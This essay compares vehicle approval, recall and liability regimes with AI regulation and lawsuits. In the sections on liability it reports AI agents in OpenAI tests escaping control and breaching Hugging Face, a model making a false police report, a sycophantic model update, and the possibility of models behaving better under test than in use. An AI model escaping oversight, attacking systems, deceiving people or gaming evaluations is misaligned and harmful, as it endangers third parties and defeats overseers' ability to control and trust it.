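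The authority then conducts or witnesses tests. It chooses the combinations of speed, road and obstacle, and the maker cannot rely on simulation alone. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view. It must also not brake hard for a manhole cover, which would be a version of the "phantom braking" that American drivers reported in Teslas. Testers simulate faults in individual components to see whether the vehicle can handle them.

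Some of the requirements are exact. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is how much faster the automated vehicle is moving than the other one, and β is its maximum deceleration, which the regulation sets at 6 m/s² if the passengers wear seat belts. The automated vehicle takes ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and another τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. If v is 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, then t is about 1.64 seconds. If there is less time than that, a collision may count as unavoidable under the regulation.

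No set of tests can establish how often a vehicle will kill someone. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula used earlier for American road deaths, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it had met the target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that since 2022 the EU has admitted driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would take more than two years to reach 30 million hours. The authority therefore has to judge the maker's argument, much as California's DMV judges a safety case. The 2026 regulation began to lift the registration limit for automated parking, where vehicles move at no more than 30 km/h.

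The certificate records the operating conditions and the software version. It allows sale throughout the EU, but each member state can still regulate how driverless vehicles operate in its traffic. After sale, the maker must report serious collisions without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. It also files an annual report that gives incidents per hour or per kilometre. NHTSA has declined to require such rates from American companies.

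### The UN's rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international approval rule for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The maximum speed was at first 60 km/h, which made the system useful mainly in traffic jams, and rose to 130 km/h in 2023. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021. The regulation is part of a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, so a maker does not have to repeat the process in each member country.

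On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless ones. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted separately to add identical rules to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a maker will be able to sell its vehicles in other member countries without further checks. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China but does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

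UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to come into force about a month after the vote, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will become a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, at the end of January 2027. Countries that voted for the 1998 version must start their own process for adopting it. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that NHTSA asked on 31 July for comments on future guidance, including chapters on safety cases and safety management. American companies would not have to follow that guidance.

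ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* describes the new rules as built on a safety case and a safety management system. The safety case must show that the driving system meets the requirements and poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft sets no single pass mark for performance. The general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

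The rules therefore leave much to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. The motoring federation FIA welcomed them, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs a further authorisation before it counts as self-driving in law. The government must find that it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

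The British standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than average human driving, which includes crashes caused by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The EU compares the vehicle with manual driving in comparable service, although it also tells manufacturers to consider data on careful and competent drivers. A robotaxi slightly safer than the average car might therefore satisfy a regulator who compares it with ordinary traffic but fail the British standard.

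Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so regulators have to define how such a driver would behave. UN Regulation 157 does this for situations where another vehicle cuts in, using a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to brake. An AI agent might similarly be compared with a careful and competent network engineer, but no regulator has specified how that engineer would behave.

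The British Act also makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the company can face criminal charges for withholding safety information or giving false safety information. As of 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Tesla's Cybercab in Austin

An American maker may not certify a vehicle if it has reason to know the certificate is false. NHTSA buys and tests a sample of vehicles after they go on sale.

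On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicles, and the agency opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the query covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency will examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on determinations that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

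The federal brake standard requires a foot control. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it could not interpret the standard to allow a car without pedals, and that Google would need an exemption or a rule change. Claims Journal reported that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed removing the pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, which suggests that the agency thought the requirement still applied to them.

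Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox certified in 2022 that its vehicle, which has no pedals, met federal safety standards. NHTSA began investigating the next year. The investigation ended in August 2025, when the agency exempted Zoox's demonstration vehicles and Zoox agreed to remove its claims that they complied.

Cybercabs can stay on the road during the audit. If NHTSA finds that they break a standard, it can order a recall and seek penalties. A software update cannot fix a missing brake pedal, so Tesla might have to refit the vehicles, withdraw them or persuade NHTSA that the violation had no consequences for safety. In Europe, an authority would have decided whether the vehicles met the standard before the first sale.

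The audit also concerns certification rather than driving. No federal standard tests whether a Cybercab stops for a pedestrian. NHTSA's planned driving standards would fill part of this gap, and its chief, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he wants makers to "know with certainty" whether they comply. A company can certify itself reliably only if the test has a clear answer. The UN's safety case depends on judgement, so it works best when someone other than the maker assesses it.

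### What approval and recall each miss

Claims Journal reported that Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The EU's tests include temporary roadworks with signs and cones, so an approval authority might have caught the fault before the public encountered it. It might also have missed the fault by testing a layout that the cars handled well. Recall is needed for situations that testers do not think of, but it happens only after some people have faced the danger.

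Approval can also fail when the test is well defined. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as a motionless steering wheel, and reduced emissions only during the test. The cars passed in Europe and in the United States, which approves emissions before sale but lets makers certify safety themselves. American regulators exposed the deception in 2015 after researchers measured emissions on the road. The EU then gave the European Commission power to have vehicles tested independently and to fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

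### What the EU AI Act requires before release

The AI Act comes closest to type approval in its rules for *high-risk systems*, such as AI used in hiring or policing. Before selling such a system, a provider must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight, and must register the system in an EU database. For most high-risk uses, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements. An outside body does so only in some cases, including certain biometric systems. The European Commission explains that a substantial modification may require a new assessment. Vehicles remain under their own approval law.

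The Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk rules. They would apply to sensitive uses such as employment by December 2027 at the latest, a delay of up to 16 months, and to AI in regulated products by August 2028 at the latest, a delay of up to 12 months. The proposal did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer must also prepare technical documentation. *Article 55* requires it to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack.

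None of this results in a certificate. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying for the Commission to assess.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

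| System | Who decides before release | Main evidence | What the authority can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle approval | National authority | Documents, audit of the maker and witnessed tests | Withdraw approval, order a recall, fine |
| British authorisation | Government, after type approval | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Suspend or withdraw authorisation, fine |
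| US self-certification | Maker | Maker's own tests and analysis | Investigate, order a recall, fine |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider | Provider's documentation and risk management | Restrict, withdraw or recall the system, fine |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer | Developer's own evaluations and documentation | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, fine |

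The rules for frontier models therefore resemble American vehicle law more than European vehicle law. The developer decides that it has complied and releases the model, and the authority can investigate later. However, the AI Act requires more paperwork in advance than American vehicle law, and the Commission can examine a model before anyone has reported a defect.

The AI Act is weaker than American self-certification in one respect. A carmaker certifies that it meets measurable standards, such as stopping distance, but a frontier developer has to decide whether it has adequately mitigated a systemic risk. Under type approval, an outsider would decide such an open-ended question. The Act combines Europe's broad standards with America's reliance on makers to certify themselves, so the Commission has to use its powers to compensate after release.

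### The conditions for approval to work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether frontier models could have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Needing approval gives a company a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and a company that plans to submit more products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

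They identify six conditions that have made this work for medicines. Automated vehicles meet most of them, and frontier AI meets fewer:

| Condition | Medicines | Automated vehicles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule | A vehicle type with a recorded software version | A set of weights, whose abilities change with fine-tuning and tools |
| Identifiable companies | The company that applies | The maker | Few developers, but a great many companies that build on their models |
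| Tests that measure risk | Clinical trials for known kinds of harm | Driving scenarios, with weak evidence on rare deaths | Tests of dangerous abilities, with no agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| Testing that outsiders can observe | Registered trials | Tests that the authority runs or witnesses | Largely up to the developer |
| Development that outsiders can observe | Hard to sell a new drug secretly | Visible once on public roads | Large training runs are detectable, but internal use is hard to see |
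| Supporting industry and institutions | A manageable number of companies, doctors and insurers | Established makers and testing companies | Few leading developers and a young auditing industry |

Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the measurement of risk as the greatest obstacles. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and trials with thousands of patients show how often it occurs. Some potential harms from AI have never happened, and nobody can assign them a reliable probability. Testers can also miss risks they have not imagined, as when financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might even learn to behave better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen programmed its engines to do.

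A regulator does not always need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It could test whether a model can break into a well-defended network and, if the model can, require specified safeguards before release. This would give the developer and the regulator a clear threshold. The approach works better for dangerous abilities than for loss of control, where the concern is what a model will do rather than what it can do.

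Lack of access to the tests is the easiest condition to change, because a law could require developers to let officials observe the tests. Enforcement would still take effort. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. If an established regulator struggles to get promised research from companies that need its approval, the Commission can expect trouble with developers that don't need its approval.

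A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf with little risk, but an unreleased AI model can still do harm if it is stolen or used internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data centres as well as releases.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. A 1906 law let the American government act against dangerous medicines only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. As evaluations improve, the AI Act could develop in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks may leave no chance to recover and learn, so waiting for a disaster to justify approval would be a poor plan.

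### Updates, tools and prompts

An authority approves a vehicle for a fixed task and operating area. A general-purpose model has neither, and its capabilities change with each update and each tool connected to it. An evaluation of a chatbot in March may reveal little about an agent that runs on an updated version of the model in June and has access to a company's servers.

Defenders of approval can reply that cars change too, and that regulators already handle this. Under UN Regulation 156, a maker needs an approved process for managing software updates. It must check whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, seek an extension or a new approval. An identification number links the approved functions to the software on the vehicle. A frontier developer could likewise record every change and repeat its evaluations after the important ones.

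The reply works well for updates the developer makes itself, although deciding which ones matter is harder. Changing a car's map display need not affect its braking, but Ullrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning a neural network can invalidate all the earlier evidence. A regulator might therefore have to presume that every retraining is important until the developer shows otherwise.

It works less well for changes that customers make. A business can connect a model to its payment system without telling the developer, whereas a robotaxi passenger cannot give the car new controls. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and connecting a tool uses none.

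Prompts are a smaller problem than they seem, because they are inputs, like the traffic around a car, and no authority tests every possible arrangement of traffic. Cars and AI agents differ more in what they can do in response. A car can steer, accelerate and brake, and it can usually stop in a safe place when it cannot interpret its surroundings. An agent with access to a computer has far more possible actions, and stopping halfway through a task may leave a server broken or a payment half made.

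The company audit is the part of vehicle approval that would transfer best to AI developers. A certificate for a developer's safety management would not depend on a fixed product or operating area. It could cover how the developer isolates its tests, monitors its agents and decides to release a model, and it could apply during internal use too. By withdrawing the certificate, an authority could act against all of the developer's models at once. Signatories to the Code of Practice already commit to writing a safety framework, but no authority has to certify it before a release.

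### Recalling a model

Recalling a model that runs only on its developer's servers can be faster than any vehicle recall. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users did not have to bring anything in for repair, and nobody could keep using the faulty version. OpenAI made the decision itself, whereas Avride's recall legally required the company to describe the defect and report on the repair.

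A regulator that wanted to order a recall would first have to decide what counts as a defect. A car that veers into the next lane is plainly faulty, but a model that finds weaknesses in software may be doing exactly what its customers pay for, even if a criminal could use the same ability. An agent that attacks a company without being told to is more like the veering car, and would be a better basis for a recall.

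The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer can do none of these to model weights that others have downloaded. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

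Incentives also make a downloaded model harder to recall than a car. Most car owners want a dangerous fault repaired, and registration records help the maker find them. Nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model, and those who intend to misuse it have good reason to keep the old version. Ordinary businesses might switch to a safer replacement, which would reduce accidents but do little about deliberate misuse.

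When a published model turns out to be dangerous, someone other than its developer may have to provide the remedy. If the model is good at exploiting a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker can fix the flaw, but there may be no comparable fix if the model helps people make a biological weapon.

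## Court claims against Tesla and against OpenAI

Permits, reporting orders and recalls depend on a government agency, but someone injured by a product can sue without waiting for an agency to act. Most of these claims rest on negligence or strict product liability. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone else harm. *Strict product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. Besides compensation, a court may award *punitive damages* to punish especially bad conduct and deter others from it.

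In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, roughly 160 times the fine NHTSA imposed on Cruise. The claims against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage.

### The Florida crash and the verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone. As he reached for it, the car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into a couple standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

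McGee settled separately with Angulo and the family of Benavides. They also sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective because it lacked a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Under Florida law, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design left the product unreasonably dangerous.

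Tesla's best evidence was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs' best evidence came from the car's computer. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car. Tesla had said it could not find the file with this data. The plaintiffs' expert recovered it and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose.

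The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, which made it liable for about $43 million, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). McGee bore the other two-thirds of the fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which is more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

### Tesla's appeal

Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and a U.S. Chamber of Commerce page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the case as pending in August. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026) and three other trade groups argue that the missing features were not customary in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more phantom braking. They warn that manufacturers will leave out new safety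 technology if including one feature exposes them to claims that they should have included others.

The warning about phantom braking is fair, but the argument from industry custom is weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a driver-assistance system that used a camera to track the driver's eyes and worked only on mapped, divided highways. That year, after investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and monitor drivers better. A jury could reasonably conclude that Tesla knew of the danger and had workable ways to address it.

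The punitive award may be easier to overturn. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply Florida's cap, which is generally three times the compensation. The award would exceed a cap of about $128 million, which is three times Tesla's share, but not a cap of $387 million, which is three times the victims' full losses.

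The verdict, which may not stand, came more than six years after the crash. NHTSA had already secured a recall of over two million Teslas in December 2023 because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The trial brought out evidence about one crash and awarded its victims compensation, but the recall changed the cars sooner.

### How fault moves from driver to maker

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could foresee drivers becoming inattentive and did too little about it.

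As automation increases, it becomes harder for a carmaker to blame the driver. At Level 3, the person at the wheel can look away until the system alerts them to take over, so a dispute may depend on whether the warning came in time. A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to warn. The pedestrian dragged by the Cruise car in San Francisco could also have sued the human driver who first hit her, but that driver had fled. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

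Criminal law has sometimes lagged behind this change. Uber's car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Britain's 2024 Act, by contrast, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised vehicle drives itself.

AI developers face a similar change as their products become more autonomous. A person can decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice, but a customer who lets an agent work unattended for hours has much less chance to catch a mistake. No customer was involved when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the models, set the task and run the computers, so there is almost nobody else to blame unless a court finds that Hugging Face's own security was careless.

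### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit relies on two older bodies of law. One is *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

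California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, but the state alleges wider harm. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer is now at risk and should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

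The state wants a court order that would end the alleged violations and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations, though it is hard to say what profit an internal test produced. Civil penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count each misleading communication, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

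OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first reply supports regulating the whole industry more than it defends OpenAI's own testing. The second could matter more in court, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

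California will still have to show that a series of computer intrusions, none known to have injured anyone, was a public nuisance. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. California has a better argument on that point because OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers.

A lawsuit also gives the state a stronger way to get information than the earlier subpoenas, which Bonta says OpenAI answered with blog posts, public material and a few dozen redacted messages. State lawyers can question executives under oath and ask the judge to compel OpenAI to produce documents. The testimony and documents could fill some of the gaps in METR and Redwood's inquiry, whose scope OpenAI limited.

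### Why SB 53 was not enough

California's Office of Emergency Services had already said that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so suing over a missing report would have been awkward for Attorney General Bonta. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but those frameworks concern catastrophic risk. The penalty for violating SB 53 is a fine, but Bonta wanted to change how OpenAI tests its models.

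Nuisance and unfair-competition law do not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" practices. In September Bonta named both SB 53 and consumer-protection law as tools for holding AI developers to account. But failing to report the breach can't be the unlawful practice if the breach never triggered SB 53's reporting duty.

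The older laws are flexible, but they don't specify in advance how well a developer must isolate a test. A judge would decide that afterwards and could then order OpenAI to meet detailed requirements. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt. Such an order would resemble the conditions on a driving permit more closely than SB 53 does, though it would bind only OpenAI.

Four days before Bonta sued, a coalition of advocacy groups filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents besides the Hugging Face breach, including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

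Unlike Bonta, these groups must show that they lost money or property, as the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to respond to a threat, but the companies will probably dispute whether these groups did so. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue over a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

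### Suits over harm to users

Most of the other claims against OpenAI concern people who used ChatGPT. The best known is Raine v. OpenAI, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability for a defective design and a failure to warn. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

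In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was designed to please its users and therefore reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. They are likely to ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and records of known risks.

State governments have brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, nuisance and deceptive practices, and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 14 October eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI separately. These states coordinated their suits, sharing the same lawyers and using long identical passages in their complaints (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another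 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Some claims involve harm to people who never used the chatbot. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. This case is more relevant to catastrophic misuse than the Raines' case, because a criminal made the final decision to cause harm. If courts hold that a user's crime always ends the developer's responsibility, liability will do little to discourage developers from releasing models that can help build weapons.

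### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies to products, and courts have traditionally not extended it to services. A car is plainly a product, but OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated California cases, according to the National Law Review. If the court agreed, the strict-liability claims would fail, though negligence claims could continue.

A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, reached a different result for another chatbot in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son. Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, treating the chatbot as a product because Garcia objected to features of its design. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The defendants later agreed to settle, so no appeals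 court reviewed the ruling. It does not bind judges in California.

It is sensible to base liability on design, because a company that sells the same software to millions of people is more like a manufacturer than a lawyer advising one client. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that an influential restatement of American liability law allows courts to treat software as a product when people receive and use it much as they would a physical one. The usual test for a defect is harder to apply to an AI model than to a car. An engineer can point to a missing camera in a Tesla, but may not be able to identify which part of a model's training produced a particular answer, or show that another design would have avoided it.

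For the Hugging Face breach, the answer may not matter much. One of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI was running both in its own test, so Hugging Face could more easily argue that OpenAI tested them carelessly than that OpenAI sold it a defective product.

### Europe's new directive and the one it withdrew

The European Union has partly settled by legislation whether software counts as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, even when customers use it over the internet. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, including defects introduced by their own updates. OpenAI's distinction between a product and a software-based service would therefore be a much weaker defense in Europe.

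The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help a family that had chat logs but no access to OpenAI's training records.

Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim never uses for work. The preamble states that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful advice is information or the result of defective software.

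Only individuals can claim under the directive, which excludes Hugging Face. The directive also applies only to products the maker has put on the market, so it would not cover damage from a model that a developer was only testing internally.

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have reached further. It covered fault-based claims, including some by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in certain cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI must therefore rely on national law, which varies among the 27 member states.

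### Safety frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

American courts often consider an industry's customs and standards when deciding what reasonable care required, so published safety standards can affect negligence cases even when no law requires a company to follow them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight for this reason.

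Courts can also demand more than an industry normally does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo in a storm. Most tugboats had no such radio, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it might have saved. The judge, Learned Hand, later put this reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

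B < P × L

Suppose an isolated test network would cost $5 million and prevent a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a developer that omitted the network would be negligent. For the worst AI risks, though, nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

A company's own safety framework can avoid some of that difficulty because it names the precautions the company considers necessary. California is already making this kind of argument by alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. SB 53 makes such arguments easier because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

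But this gives companies a reason to promise less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models reached certain danger thresholds. The tugboat case offers some protection, because a court could still find an entire industry careless. Kierans and colleagues argue persuasively that voluntary standards can influence judges, but they rely on general principles and examples from other industries, not on decided cases against frontier developers.

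### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development and use of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. A developer would then have to pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would not need to prove negligence by identifying a precaution the developer had missed.

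A disaster too large for any company to pay for is a harder problem. Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In one example, an AI system is told to run a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The participants' injuries are ordinary and compensable, but they are also evidence that the developer released a system that will deceive people and might have done something far worse.

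The calculation is simple in principle. Let p be the probability that a system causes an unpayable disaster, L the loss from that disaster, and q the probability that it causes a smaller accident for which a court can award damages. The extra damages in the smaller case should be:

D = pL / q

If a system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss from that disaster is $10 million. If the system also has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident, D is $100 million. The developer then faces an expected payment of $10 million before any disaster occurs, which gives it a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing one.

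Weil's proposal addresses a gap, since ordinary compensation for the Hugging Face breach would be small even if the breach revealed a serious danger. But a jury would have to estimate p, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $1 million in damage, Weil's award would be 100 times that, while Tesla is already contesting a ratio of less than five to one.

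A possible $100 million award would also give a developer more reason to conceal a near miss, so Weil's proposal would need a reliable duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them.

### Miller's case for relying on liability

Andrew Miller, an author who specialises in transport innovation, wants liability to be almost the only rule for automated driving. At a Harvard Law School event, Miller argued that companies should certify that their vehicles are safe and pay for any incident those vehicles cause. Miller worries that taxi drivers, trucking unions and other competitors will use regulation to keep a safer technology off the roads. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, replied that regulators serve the public and can reasonably choose different approaches. Arizona relies more on liability, while California puts safety first.

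Miller cites Cruise as a company destroyed by one incident. But Cruise lost its driverless service because California's DMV suspended its permits, not because it had to compensate the pedestrian. General Motors had invested billions of dollars in the company and could have afforded a $12 million settlement.

Miller's proposal is still plausible for ordinary crashes. They happen often enough for a company to learn what its mistakes cost, investigators can usually identify the vehicle, and the company can pay. Some harms from AI also meet these conditions:

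| Harm | Frequent? | Traceable? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | Yes | Usually, through activity logs | Usually |
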